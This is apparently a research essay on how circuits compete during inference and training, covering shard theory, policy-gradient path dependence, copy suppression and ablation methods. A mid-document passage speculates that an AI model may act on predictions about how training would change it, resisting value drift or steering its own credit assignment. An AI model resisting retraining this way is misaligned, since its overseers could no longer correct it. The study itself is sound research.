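Suppose the model with the two circuits for A and B first writes a sentence in favour of one action, and that it picks A for this sentence with a probability of 0.62. The sentence adds 1 to the logit of the action it favours, so the final probability of A is 0.82 after a sentence for A and 0.38 after a sentence for B. Averaged over many attempts, the model chooses A 65% of the time, only slightly more often than the 62% without reasoning. In any one attempt, though, the result depends heavily on which action the first sentence favoured, and that was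 partly a matter of chance.

This is a reason to study many possible continuations, not only the text that a model happened to write. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) proposes resampling, which means stopping the text after a given sentence and having the model continue it repeatedly. The paper compares the role of the chain of thought in a reasoning model to that of activations in a forward pass. In the toy example, resampling before and after the first sentence would show that sentence's effect.

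The comparison of plans that Pope and Turner describe may also be visible in a model's written reasoning. A model may list the reasons for one plan, then those for another, and choose between them. But one circuit that has learned how people write about difficult choices could produce both lists. Macar and colleagues also point out that a chain of thought doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. To show that two shards are involved, researchers would have to find separate internal influences behind the two lists and change one influence without changing the other.

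### From adding to bargaining

Two circuits that add to different logits meet the definition of inference competition used here, because they favour incompatible actions and strengthening either one makes the other's action less likely. But neither circuit responds to the other. Inhibition is competition in a fuller sense, because one circuit changes what another contributes. The suppressor heads in GPT-2 are somewhere in between. They specifically target the word that other heads promote, but they lower its logit without changing what the copying heads contribute.

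Shard theorists often go further and speak of bargaining. Udell expects shards that care about human values to bargain on our behalf, and Lang describes a proposal by Turner in which shards eventually reach a "values handshake". In this scenario, once the agent can reflect on its own shards, the shards agree to divide the future according to each one's chance of winning an open conflict.

Adding circuits' outputs together can produce a compromise, so a compromise alone is not evidence of bargaining. Suppose one circuit adds 2 to the logit of action A and 1.5 to that of action C, and another adds 2 to the logit of action B and 1.5 to that of C. Alone, the first circuit would make A the most likely action and the second would make B the most likely. Together they give C a logit of 3, which makes it the most likely action at 58%. C is a compromise because it ranks second for each circuit, but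 neither circuit's output depends on the other's.

Bargaining would require one circuit to give something up because of what it gets in return. For example, suppose one circuit pushes with a strength of 2 in a first decision and 1 in a second, while its rival pushes the opposite way with strengths of 1 and 2. If the logits add up, each circuit's favored option is chosen 73% of the time in the decision where it pushes harder. If each circuit didn't push at all in the other decision, that figure would rise to 88% for both.

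A researcher could look for such a trade by measuring the rival circuit's push in the first decision, with and without a second decision to follow. If the circuits' pushes simply add together, the rival's push should be the same in both cases. If the circuits are trading, it should weaken only when a second decision is coming and the first circuit will push less in that decision. Past rewards could also have produced this pattern without any trade. To rule that out, the researcher would have to change what the network predicts about the first circuit's later behaviour and see whether the rival's push changes with it. The experiments on mazes and on recalled facts each examined one choice at a time, so they could not have detected such a trade.

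## How an agent's choices decide which circuits are trained next

In reinforcement learning, competition between circuits when the agent acts can affect their competition during training. A forward pass doesn't change any weights, but it produces an action that affects what the agent experiences next. For example, if a child's habit of avoiding sweets outweighs its liking for them at the door of a sweet shop, the child walks past and learns nothing from the sweets inside.

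The policy gradient shows how this happens when we write it as a sum over states:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

Here $d_\pi(s)$ measures how often the agent visits state $s$, with later visits counting for less. The agent's behaviour therefore affects the gradient through both the states it reaches and the actions it tries there. A circuit that is active only in states the agent never visits gets no gradient, however much reward it could have earned there. It can change only through weights it shares with other circuits or through side effects such as weight decay.

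This cannot happen when a network trains on a fixed dataset. The network's outputs don't affect how often each input appears, so even if other circuits override a circuit on an input, that circuit is still active the next time the input appears.

### Learning only from one's own attempts

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) analyzes an agent that learns from its own attempts in a task with two contexts and two actions, where a different action earns the reward in each context. If $u$ is the probability of the right action in a context, the gradient for that context is proportional to $u(1-u)$, compared with $1-u$ in supervised learning. The extra factor $u$ appears because a reward, unlike a label, can strengthen the right action only after the agent has chosen it.

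A context with a slow start can also get worse if it shares weights with another. In Schaul and colleagues' example, the two contexts share a weight that favours the same action in both. With $g_i = u_i(1-u_i)$, the agent improves in the first context at the rate

$$\frac{du_1}{dt} = 2g_1^2 - g_1g_2.$$

Suppose the agent chooses correctly 10% of the time in the first context and 50% of the time in the second. The rate is about −0.006 for the first context and +0.10 for the second, so the agent gets worse in the first context, where it was already weaker. With supervised learning from the same starting point, both rates would be positive (0.117 and 0.025).

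In simulations that started from low performance, 20% of the runs hit a plateau where learning almost stopped. The plateaus disappeared when the contexts had separate weights, when the agent explored uniformly at random, or when it learned from the right answers. Performance in the neglected context usually recovered eventually, because the gradient for the other context vanishes once the agent has learned it. But in these simulations both contexts kept coming up regardless of what the agent did, and an agent that can avoid a context might never return to it.

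### The health shard and the candy store

Chan's summary of shard theory reports an argument that agentic shards gradually take control of an agent by steering it away from situations that would reinforce other shards. Agentic shards pursue a specific goal strategically in all contexts, while other shards are little more than reflexes. For example, a shard for being healthy might steer someone away from a candy store. The candy shard then doesn't activate, so no reward strengthens it, while the health shard continues to be reinforced. According to the argument, regularisation may speed this up by removing circuits that are no longer used.

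In a footnote, Chan illustrates this with shards that each output a single logit. The softmax of these logits gives the probability that the agent follows each shard. If the health shard's logit rises from 2 to 5 while the candy shard's stays at 2, the agent's probability of following the candy shard falls from 50% to about 5%.

This calculation assumes that both shards are active in the same context, whereas the argument concerns a candy shard that is inactive because the agent stays away from candy. If the agent does end up in the store, the outcome depends on how much of the health shard's growth carries over there. Suppose the health shard contributes a logit of 5 at home but only 0.5 in front of the sweets, where the candy shard contributes 2. The candy shard then wins 82% of the time, even though no reward has strengthened it for years. Udell's drinker is in the same position when he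 encounters something related to alcohol despite his precautions.

Defining agentic shards as active in all contexts avoids the problem, but this is a strong assumption in a theory about contextually activated computations. The footnote also assumes that the health shard's logit keeps growing. Under a policy gradient, growth slows as the agent becomes more certain to take the action the shard promotes, and it stops if the resulting reward no longer exceeds the baseline. Chan expected agents to become more coherent over time, but he wasn't sure whether this would look like some shards taking control or like shards merging.

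### How avoidance affects a circuit

A toy calculation separates the effects of avoidance and decay. Suppose a circuit gains 0.01 in strength each time the agent visits its situation and loses 0.1% of its strength in every episode. If the agent visits in a fraction $v$ of episodes, the average change per episode is

$$\Delta s = 0.01\,v - 0.001\,s,$$

which is zero at $s = 10v$. Two circuits whose situations the agent visits in 90% and 10% of episodes therefore settle at strengths of 9 and 1. If the agent starts to avoid the second situation and visits it in only 1% of episodes, the second circuit falls towards 0.1.

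| Episodes since avoidance began | Strength with decay | Strength without decay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 1.10 |
| 5,000 | 0.11 | 1.50 |

Without decay, avoidance preserves the circuit, and the rare visits even strengthen it a little. Lang makes the related point in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* that some algorithms would freeze the agent's behaviour if a developer replaced the reward function with one that never rewards anything.

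Avoidance can even protect a circuit from being unlearned. If the store started selling awful candy, an agent that still went there would soon lose its candy habit, while one that stayed away would keep it.

So far the visit rates have been fixed, but in a real agent they depend on the circuits' strengths. Suppose the agent enters one of two equally rewarding situations in each episode, choosing with a softmax over the two circuits' strengths, which start at 1 and 0.9. With the same gain and decay as before, the small lead at first doubles about every 170 episodes. On average, the leading circuit ends up near 10 and the other near 0.0005. Without decay, the lead also grows until the agent almost always makes the same choice, but the losing circuit levels off at about 3.25. The agent's behaviour becomes equally one-sided in both cases, but without decay it keeps a substantial circuit for the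 option it has stopped choosing.

The fixed gain per visit exaggerates this effect. With an accurate baseline, two equally good options would drift apart only by chance.

### Value drift

Turner defines value drift as what happens when reinforcement substantially changes the balance of power among the shards active in everyday situations. For example, the large reward from cocaine strengthens the decision to take it so much that the resulting shard activates in an unusually wide range of situations.

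His longer example concerns Alice, an atheist dating a religious man named Rick. Alice has developed shards for making Rick happy and for having him like her. Turner supposes that these shards query her world model, the part of her mind that predicts what will happen, and find a plan in which she converts. Her other shards would oppose the plan if it were presented openly, so the Rick shards promote reasons for going to church that Alice can accept, such as that it is respectful or that she can leave if she notices herself being persuaded. She goes, has rewarding experiences there, develops a religion shard, and eventually converts.

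One commenter objected that the shards in this theory share a single world model, so if the Rick shards can use it to predict that churchgoing will lead to conversion, the atheism shard can too and should oppose churchgoing just as strongly. Turner replied that some queries to the world model may be unconscious and invisible to certain shards, and that a shard could learn to make such queries without being an agent. He had already said in the post that he was unsure how the concealment would work.

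Another commenter thought no shard needed to plan the conversion. Alice has many fragments of possible plans, such as being close to Rick or sitting in church while disagreeing with the sermon. The fragments that none of her shards strongly oppose combine into a decision to go to church. A third commenter suggested that something as simple as a pang of longing when she loses Rick's approval might explain much of the conversion.

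These simpler versions still explain the drift, which only requires that her present shards take her to a place where rewards strengthen a new one. Turner's version also predicts that if Alice became convinced churchgoing would never change her beliefs, this would remove one of the reasons the Rick shards promote it. If nobody planned the conversion, becoming convinced of this should make no such difference.

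Udell's *Shard Theory* gives examples of people who prevent their values from drifting. Someone might turn down an offer from the best law school because they dislike their own egotism and expect the school to reward it. Many people avoid heroin because they foresee that it would strengthen one desire at the expense of everything else they care about. In both cases the person acts on a prediction about how an experience would change them. An AI model may likewise act on predictions about how training would change it.

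An agent might be able to resist such changes without foreseeing them. One proposed experiment would train an agent to jump high in a game, then introduce green potions that reduce its jumping ability but multiply its reward. Drinking the first potion would strengthen the agent's habit of drinking them, but it would also teach the agent that potions interfere with jumping. That might be enough for its established jumping circuits to prevent a second drink. The proposer expected the agent to avoid the potions, but acknowledged that the result would depend on which lesson the agent learned faster.

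The agent could also control its thoughts to affect which circuits are active when a reward arrives. Turner imagines a kidnapper who stimulates a victim's reward circuitry to turn them into an addict. If the victim could vividly imagine saving a puppy, the reward might strengthen their altruism instead. He doubts humans can deceive their own credit assignment so thoroughly. A gradient would also change every other computation that contributed to the outcome, including any that represented what was really happening.

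### Early experience and exploration

If actions affect later training, two agents with the same reward function can end up different because of what happened early on. This is called path dependence. Chan's extreme example is an agent that starts with pessimistic value estimates and always chooses the action with the highest estimate. If it values two actions at 0 and happens to try one that gives a reward of 0.1, it keeps choosing that action and never learns that the other gives a reward of 1.

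Shard theorists expect strong path dependence in the values of agents trained with almost all current methods. Chan considered some path dependence uncontroversial, especially when agents explore too little. But he thought training for high reward on many tasks would work against idiosyncratic values, and pretraining on large amounts of data or imitating humans would solve many exploration problems.

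A commenter replied that training can strengthen only what an agent has done. A game might contain a glitch that gives an enormous reward after 300 precise actions, but an agent that never performs them will not learn to exploit it. Longer training may not help if the agent settles into other strategies first. The commenter hadn't checked the mathematics, but a short calculation supports the point. If the chance of finding the glitch stays at 0.1% per episode, an agent will almost certainly find it within 5,000 episodes. If the chance starts at 0.1% and shrinks by 1% of its current value each episode, the agent has only about a 10% chance of ever finding it.

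Experiments show that early experience can have a lasting influence. Many agents store their experiences in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that early experiences dominate the buffer and that agents overfit to them, including any noise in them. The agents also lost plasticity, the ability to keep learning, most rapidly at the very start of training. Noisy observations made this worse. Periodically resetting the network helped, and the agents lost less plasticity after each successive reset. The noise came from the environment, so these results don't show that an agent's own choices produced the problem. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026), a review, describes feedback loops that could connect an agent's choices to the influence of early experience, in which the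 agent gives too much weight to early interactions or persists in a belief it formed early.

### Openings a language model stops using

Language models trained with reinforcement learning usually receive problems from a fixed list, so they can't avoid any of them. But a model continues from its own words, so what it writes early in a solution determines which partial solutions it practises completing.

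Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, studied this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine a few numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 make 24 as 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 or as 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. A computer program can list all the solutions, so Zhou and Li could tell which ones a model no longer found. They grouped solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and operation, such as "4 ×". The probability of solving a puzzle through opening $b$ is then

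$$P(\text{solve via } b) = P(b)\,P(\text{valid completion}\mid b).$$

The researchers examined two training runs on small Qwen models, one with Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) and one with GRPO. For the last row of the table, they wrote the opening themselves and let the model continue.

| Early in training → late in training | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on a single attempt | 5.1% → 28.5% | 12.1% → 42.9% |
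| Share of all solutions found in 320 attempts | 33.7% → 11.1% | 46.7% → 26.8% |
| Valid completions from a supplied opening | 11.3% → 21.2% | 13.1% → 18.8% |

The models became more accurate but found fewer of the possible solutions. They also got better at completing solutions from a supplied opening. The late PPO model solved puzzles through the tested openings 21.2% of the time when given the opening, but only 1.8% of the time when it wasn't. Zhou and Li's explanation is that an opening that does relatively badly early on loses probability, so the model samples it less and learns less from it, and any later success has less effect.

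This is close to the feedback in the toy calculation, but the model didn't lose the ability to finish the solutions it neglected, probably because different solutions require much the same arithmetic, which it kept practising through the openings it still chose. The result therefore doesn't show that a separate circuit for each neglected solution survived. The change in openings was partly reversible. When Zhou and Li blended the weights of some of the PPO model's late layers with those from step 50, the model found 37% more solutions without losing accuracy on single attempts.

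A model trained by supervised fine-tuning kept more than twice as much coverage of solutions as one trained by reinforcement learning. We would expect this if fixed data keep supplying the rarer openings, but the two methods also differ in other ways. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) isolates one of these differences. In its experiment, copies of a language model trained on the same data and differed only in whether their answers affected their rewards. The copies whose answers had affected their rewards learned faster in later training. Past control over rewards can therefore affect later learning even when it doesn't change the training data.

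Learning to solve one problem can also harm another through shared weights. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, express this for a response $y$ to problem $x$ with advantage $A$. Training on it changes the log-probability of a response $y'$ to another problem $x'$ by about

$$\eta\,A\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x),\ \nabla_\theta\log\pi(y'\mid x')\big\rangle.$$

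If the two gradients point in partly opposite directions, strengthening $y$ weakens $y'$. When the step size times the advantage is 0.1 and the dot product of the gradients is −0.5, $y'$ becomes about 5% less likely. If the model already rarely produced $y'$, it will seldom sample it afterward, so training will have few chances to reverse the drop.

In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, average accuracy rose during training, but after about 300 steps the trained models were less likely than the original model to solve a problem at least once in 256 attempts. This decline correlated strongly with interference between problems. They improved the chance of success over many attempts by concentrating training on problems the model rarely solves and preserving its earlier behaviour.

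The narrowing isn't inevitable, and it can hide gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. The model learned to solve a noticeable fraction of the problems it initially couldn't solve in 256 attempts, but it also lost the ability to solve others, and these losses increasingly offset the gain. When the researchers restricted updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts, the trained model outperformed the original on difficult tests.

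*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that longer training may reverse the narrowing. At first, the model mostly samples options that are already likely, and training strengthens the better ones. Once their probabilities have stabilised, training can start to strengthen options that began as unlikely but earn more reward. The model still has to sample these options occasionally, so their recovery depends on how much exploration remains by then.

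## How the two kinds of competition come apart, and how to test for each

Two circuits that push towards the same answer often compete during training, while two that push in opposite directions can help each other grow. A short calculation shows why and where to expect exceptions. This also affects how to interpret experiments, because removing a circuit from a trained network and training a network without it can give opposite results.

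### The sign of a product

Suppose two circuits have strengths $g$ and $h$, and on a given input each unit of strength moves the output by $u$ and $v$ respectively. With target $y$, the loss is

$$L = \tfrac12\,(y - gu - hv)^2,$$

and gradient descent changes $g$ in proportion to $u(y-gu-hv)$. Differentiating the loss with respect to both strengths shows how the growth of one circuit affects the other:

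$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial g\,\partial h} = uv.$$

Each unit of growth in $h$ lowers the growth rate of $g$ by $uv$, and $g$ has the same effect on $h$. If both circuits push the output up, the product is positive and growth in each reduces the other's gradient. This is how the two circuits in the earlier example came to contribute 0.8 and 0.2. If one pushes up and the other down, the product is negative, so growth in each raises the other's growth rate. When the output has several components, $u$ and $v$ are vectors and their dot product replaces $uv$.

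In this simple model, circuits that agree at inference compete in training. But competition in training depends on the product averaged over all the training data, whereas conflict at inference depends on the product for a single input. Suppose two circuits each push with strength 1, in the same direction on 90% of the training inputs and in opposite directions on the rest. The average product is 0.8, so they compete in training overall, but they also conflict at inference on inputs like the remaining 10%.

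The conflict may appear only on inputs unlike any in the training data. In Singh and colleagues' experiments with handwritten characters, copying and learned associations favoured the same label on every training sequence. They favoured different labels only in the test with swapped labels.

### Learning to subtract

Now suppose the target is 1 and the first circuit always contributes 1.5. The second circuit then learns to contribute −0.5, as in the earlier calculation about steering. If the first circuit had been absent from the start, the second would have learned to contribute +1.

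An overshooting circuit would normally shrink. If both circuits started at 1.5 and 0 and changed at the same rate, they would settle at 1.25 and −0.25. But the first circuit may be needed at full strength on other inputs. Suppose half of the training inputs activate only the first circuit and have a target of 1.5, while the other half activate both and have a target of 1. Then only 1.5 and −0.5 fit all the data.

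Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, produced a similar effect in a small transformer. Each sequence showed two labeled characters and then repeated one of them, and the network had to copy that character's label. The researchers forced one head in the second layer to attend only to the wrong label throughout training. The network learned to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one. When they forced the head to attend equally to both labels, the network ignored that head and solved the task with others.

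The suppressor heads in GPT-2 small, which lower the logit of a word that other heads are copying, may have formed in this way. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers predict a second "love", and one suppressor head attends to the first "love" and lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely. By the paper's measure, this mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text.

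Cross-entropy training pushes down a wrong word's logit in proportion to the word's probability. If copying gives a wrong word a probability of 40%, the downward gradient on its logit is 0.4, compared with 0.001 for a wrong word at 0.1%. Copying thus creates the error that can train a suppressor.

McDougall and colleagues offer three theories, which they call speculative, of why suppressor heads form. The heads might reduce overconfidence, correct an early habit of naive copying, or counteract a tendency to repeat the current word in models that use the same matrix to read words in and to score them at the output. The third theory can't explain the weaker suppression they found in Pythia models, which use separate matrices. They suggest checking whether copying or suppression appears first during training.

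*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) traced this order in three Pythia models. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that appears once. Early in training, the models preferred the repeated name. In the smallest model, with 160 million weights, accuracy in choosing between the two names fell to 31.7% at step 2,000, although its general language loss was improving. Accuracy also fell below 50% in all nine of the other runs of that size, which had different seeds, starting weights or data orders.

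At this low point, some heads were already copying the repeated name. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with their averages on sentences without a repeated name, the preference for the right name improved. In the table for the smallest model, the head that later suppressed the repeated name most was almost inactive at this point.

| Training step | Suppressor's attention to the repeated name | Its direct effect on that name's score |
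|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.9% | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 84.9% | −1.34 |
| 143,000 (end) | 93.4% | −6.22 |

Dahiya and Blondin then moved the trained weights of this head into the model from step 2,000 and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose to 68.7%. Across the three models, moving the weights closed 35% to 68% of the gap between the early and final preference for the right name.

The calculation predicts this order if copying leads to suppression, but the order doesn't establish the cause. The transplant shows that the suppressor's weights help an early model, but not that copying led training to produce them. Dahiya and Blondin say that settling this would require changing the training data or how copying develops during training, then measuring the effect on suppression.

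In GPT-2, suppressor heads come after the copying heads and receive their output, but suppression doesn't require this arrangement. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found similar heads working in parallel with copying heads in small networks, where neither could receive the other's output. The suppressors seemed to help calibrate the copying heads. The shared loss can coordinate two such heads during training even if no information passes between them in the forward pass.

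### Where the pattern breaks down

Even without architectural complications, opposition doesn't always increase the gradient. With cross-entropy, the gradient on the right answer's logit is $1-p$, where $p$ is its probability. If a network starts with 1,000 equally likely answers, this gradient is 0.999, so a circuit that favours a wrong answer can raise it to at most 1. The theorem in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* about memorised pairs that deprive an induction head of gradient is consistent with this. A wrong memorised pair leaves the head's gradient unchanged, apart from an error that shrinks as the vocabulary grows. A confident wrong circuit therefore creates a gradient for suppressing its answer but adds little to the gradient for promoting the right one.

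Gates can make circuits compete in training whether the circuits favour the same answer or different ones. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* describes a kinetic competition between two subcircuits. In this competition, moving the gate from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the second subcircuit's gradient to a fifth of its value for the same error at the output.

Limited capacity has the same effect. If two circuits need the same attention head to attend to different positions, strengthening one hinders the other, whichever direction each pushes the output. This may have happened in Singh and colleagues' study of handwritten characters, where the loss on their test of learned associations rose briefly while copying was forming. The loss also rose briefly in their small mathematical model. They suspect that competition caused this but don't fully understand it.

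Sampled actions can reverse the pattern. Under a policy gradient with two actions whose advantages differ by 1, the expected gradient on the better action's logit is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is that action's probability. If $p$ is 0.1 and a second circuit raises it to 0.3, the first circuit's gradient increases from 0.09 to 0.21. Two circuits that favour the same rare action therefore help each other, because each makes the agent try the action more often. They compete when $p$ is above 0.5, where raising $p$ from 0.7 to 0.9, for example, lowers the gradient from 0.21 to 0.09.

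Circuits that need each other's output also help each other at first. If the output is a product $ab$ and the target is 1, the mixed second derivative is

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial a\,\partial b} = 2ab - 1,$$

which is negative until the product reaches half the target. With $a = b = 0.1$, the gradient on $a$ is about 0.10, and doubling $b$ raises it to about 0.20.

An induction head depends on several such parts. Singh and colleagues (2024) supplied some of them throughout training and let the network learn the rest. Normally the loss stayed on a long plateau and then dropped suddenly. When the network already had the part that finds the matching character, it learned to copy the label smoothly, with no plateau. Adding characters to the data slowed the learning of the final matching step but not of copying, while adding labels did the reverse.

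### Four combinations

Competition in training and competition at inference can occur together, separately or not at all.

| | Compete in training | Don't compete in training |
|---|---|---|
| **Push towards incompatible outputs** | Memorised pairs and an induction head | Copying both labels and subtracting the wrong one |
| **Don't push towards incompatible outputs** | Several induction heads in the same layer | A previous-symbol head and the induction head that uses its output |

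The memorised pairs reduce the training signal that the induction head receives, and in the trained network the two favour different symbols whenever a common symbol appears with an unusual partner. In the network that learned to subtract, one part raised the logit of the wrong label and another lowered it, but each made the other useful. A previous-symbol head and an induction head depend on each other and don't compete in either way.

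The evidence for competition among induction heads comes from the same 2024 study. The transformer had eight heads in its second layer, all of which learned to some extent to copy the right label. When the researchers silenced all but one of these heads in the trained network, the strongest still achieved 98% accuracy, but Head 2 achieved only 75%. They then repeated the training from the same starting weights with only one second-layer head active throughout. Each head, including Head 2, learned the task almost perfectly, though more slowly than the full network. Training alongside the other heads had therefore made Head 2 weaker.

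Singh and colleagues found mixed evidence for a shared residual as the explanation. If later heads had learned from the errors left by the strongest head, they should do relatively well where it fails, but they tended to do worse than usual on the 1,553 of 78,400 sequences that it got wrong, perhaps because those sequences were harder. However, when the researchers gave every head perfect attention, two of the other heads made almost no errors copying the labels that the strongest head copied least reliably. The heads may also have helped one another, since the second head to emerge in the full network was among the slowest when it trained alone.

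### Removing a circuit before or after training

The experiments with Head 2 show that ablation tests what the remaining circuits do as already trained, while retraining tests what they would have learned without the removed circuit. The table gives the output in four toy cases. The target is always 1, and the first circuit is the one removed.

| Relation between the circuits | Both present | First removed after training | First absent from the start |
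|---|---|---|---|
| Push the same way | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Push opposite ways | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Second needs the first's output | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Never active on the same inputs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row gives the output on an input that activates only the second circuit. In the first two rows, the result depends on when the first circuit was removed, so that circuit must have changed how the second one developed. A researcher who only ablated the finished network in the second row might conclude that the second circuit is harmful and could never do the task.

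Other experiments separate the possible causes more precisely.

| Experiment | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Ablate a circuit in the finished network | Does it affect this output, given the other circuits as they are? |
| Remove it from the start and retrain | Would the other circuits have developed differently without it? |
| Slow its learning without changing the forward pass | Does the outcome depend on which circuit forms first? |
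| Freeze it partway through training | Does its further growth affect the others? |
| Supply it fully formed from the start | Were the others waiting for it, or does it prevent them from forming? |
| Move its trained weights into an earlier network | Are these weights enough to change the earlier network's output? |

Retraining a model without a head also reduces its capacity, so a fair comparison removes a similar but unrelated head in another run. Slowing a circuit's learning, as in the earlier experiment with Markov chains, avoids this problem. Researchers also need several random seeds, since which circuit wins can change by chance.

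A trained network can depend on a component that it could have learned to do without. After Singh and colleagues' transformers had switched to learned associations, the second layer's heads depended on input from the first layer to determine where they attended. Removing this input lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 57.5%, close to the chance level of 50%. Yet a network with only one layer could learn the same strategy. Singh and colleagues think the two-layer networks used the first layer because the association strategy shared parts with the copying strategy.

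Conversely, a circuit can help another to form but have no visible role in the finished network. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* analyses a simplified transformer whose prediction mixes four routes from input to output. One route uses only the first attention layer. In the training sequences, the next symbol is slightly more likely than usual to match the symbol just before the current one, so training this route pushes the first layer to attend to the previous position, which an induction head needs. The finished induction head doesn't use the route, so ablating it after training would suggest that it had never mattered.

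To test its role, the researchers removed the correlation by resampling the second-to-last symbol in each training sequence. As their theory predicted, attention to the previous position then grew more slowly at first, in proportion to the square of training time instead of to training time itself.

Comparing circuits from different training runs requires caution too. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used an automated method to extract 75 circuits for copying from five Pythia models. They used common words to find some of the circuits and rare words to find others. The circuits contained different connections, but a circuit found with one group of words generally worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Repeating the extraction on the same group of words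 also gave different circuits. So if retraining without a rival produces a circuit that looks different, the researcher still has to test whether it computes anything different.

The method could detect a real difference between circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task where one cue called for copying from the prompt and another for recalling a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that six of these networks used different components for copying and recalling, and the extracted circuits differed in both function and structure.

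### Components that take over after ablation

Ablation can mislead even on the question it is suited for, because later parts of the network respond to the change. Suppose a main head adds 3 to a logit, a suppressor subtracts 1, and a backup head adds nothing, for a total of 2. If the main head is removed and the weights stay the same, the suppressor has nothing to suppress and contributes 0, while the backup head now adds 1. The total falls by only 1, although the main head was contributing 3.

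McDougall and colleagues studied this self-repair in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. Three heads are mainly responsible for copying the right name to the output. After the researchers ablated these heads, later heads compensated for part of the loss. The two suppressor heads accounted for 39% of this compensation by suppressing the right name less.

Some of the rest came from backup heads. These normally attend less to a name when the main heads are copying it. Without the main heads, they attend to the name more and copy it themselves. The main heads therefore inhibit the backup heads, but both favour the same answer. This is not inference competition as defined here, because that requires incompatible outputs. McDougall and colleagues could explain only part of how the main heads control the backup heads.

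The existence of backup heads also doesn't show whether they competed with the main heads in training. Testing that would require training a network without the main heads and checking whether the backups become stronger.

Researchers can measure the main head's direct effect by holding all later components at their original activity while ablating it. They can also silence several components at once, or all but one, which can reveal contributions that silencing one at a time can miss. In the 2024 study of induction heads, silencing any single head except the strongest barely changed accuracy, but the other seven together still achieved about 98% accuracy when the strongest was silenced.

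### Features that remain readable

A feature can also lose in only part of the network. Earlier layers may compute it while the last layer gives it hardly any weight, so the network behaves almost as if it had never learned the feature.

Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson tested for this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They trained image classifiers on data with a misleading cue, such as photographs in which most water birds appear against water. They then retrained only the last layer on a small set in which the cue no longer predicted the label. Accuracy on the worst-scoring group rose from about 75% to about 93% on the bird task, and from about 47% to about 88% on the hair-colour task described earlier.

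The frozen layers must already have contained the useful features, so the misleading cue had not stopped those layers from learning other features. Much of the failure was in how the last layer weighted the features it received. This differs from ordinary competition during inference, because correcting it required further training, though only of one layer. It also differs from a failure in which the circuit never formed.

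Kirichenko and colleagues used networks already trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, so some of the features may have formed before the misleading cue was present. In a follow-up the same year, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov and colleagues found that earlier training and architecture strongly affected feature quality. Ordinary training produced features about as good as those from methods designed to resist misleading cues. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), Tyler LaBonte and colleagues found that retraining the last layer can work even when the retraining set contains few examples from the worst-scoring group.

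In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), Phuong Quynh Le and colleagues applied last-layer retraining to medical images. They found that it could improve accuracy on the worst-scoring group, but that the retrained models were still susceptible to misleading cues.

A successful readout also doesn't show that the network was using the feature. A new last layer may pick up information that the old one ignored, and even random, untrained layers preserve some information about their input. It therefore helps to compare the result with the same readout from the network before training and from one trained without the rival cue. In the video experiments described earlier, a new classifier on the motion encoder did better when the researchers had slowed the stronger encoder during training, so some of the damage was in the motion encoder itself,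 where a new last layer couldn't repair it.

### The same dispute in animal learning

Psychologists have argued since the 1980s over whether a cue that loses to another is never learned or is learned but not expressed. The dispute began with blocking, which Leon Kamin described in the late 1960s. He trained rats to press a lever for food and then measured how much a warning signal reduced their pressing.

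In one experiment, rats received 16 pairings of a noise with a shock, then 8 pairings of the noise and a light together with the same shock. When the light later appeared alone, they scored about 0.45 on a scale where 0.5 means no fear and 0 means that the rat stops pressing entirely. Rats that had received only the 8 pairings with both signals scored about 0.05. The rats that had learned about the noise first seemed to learn little about the light.

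Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a formula for this in 1972. The strength $V_i$ of each signal present on a trial changes by

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i\,\beta\,\Big(\lambda - \sum_j V_j\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength that the shock can support, the sum includes all the signals present, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta$ set the speed of learning. The bracket is a shared residual, and the formula is gradient descent on the squared error. If the noise already has a strength of 1 and $\lambda$ is 1, the residual is zero and the light gains nothing.

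The formula also covers overshooting. If two signals have each reached a strength of 1 separately and then appear together with a new one, followed by the usual shock, the residual is −1. With equal learning rates, the new signal ends up at −⅓. Edwin Kremer reported in 1978 that a new signal trained this way came to inhibit fear, even though a shock had followed it every time.

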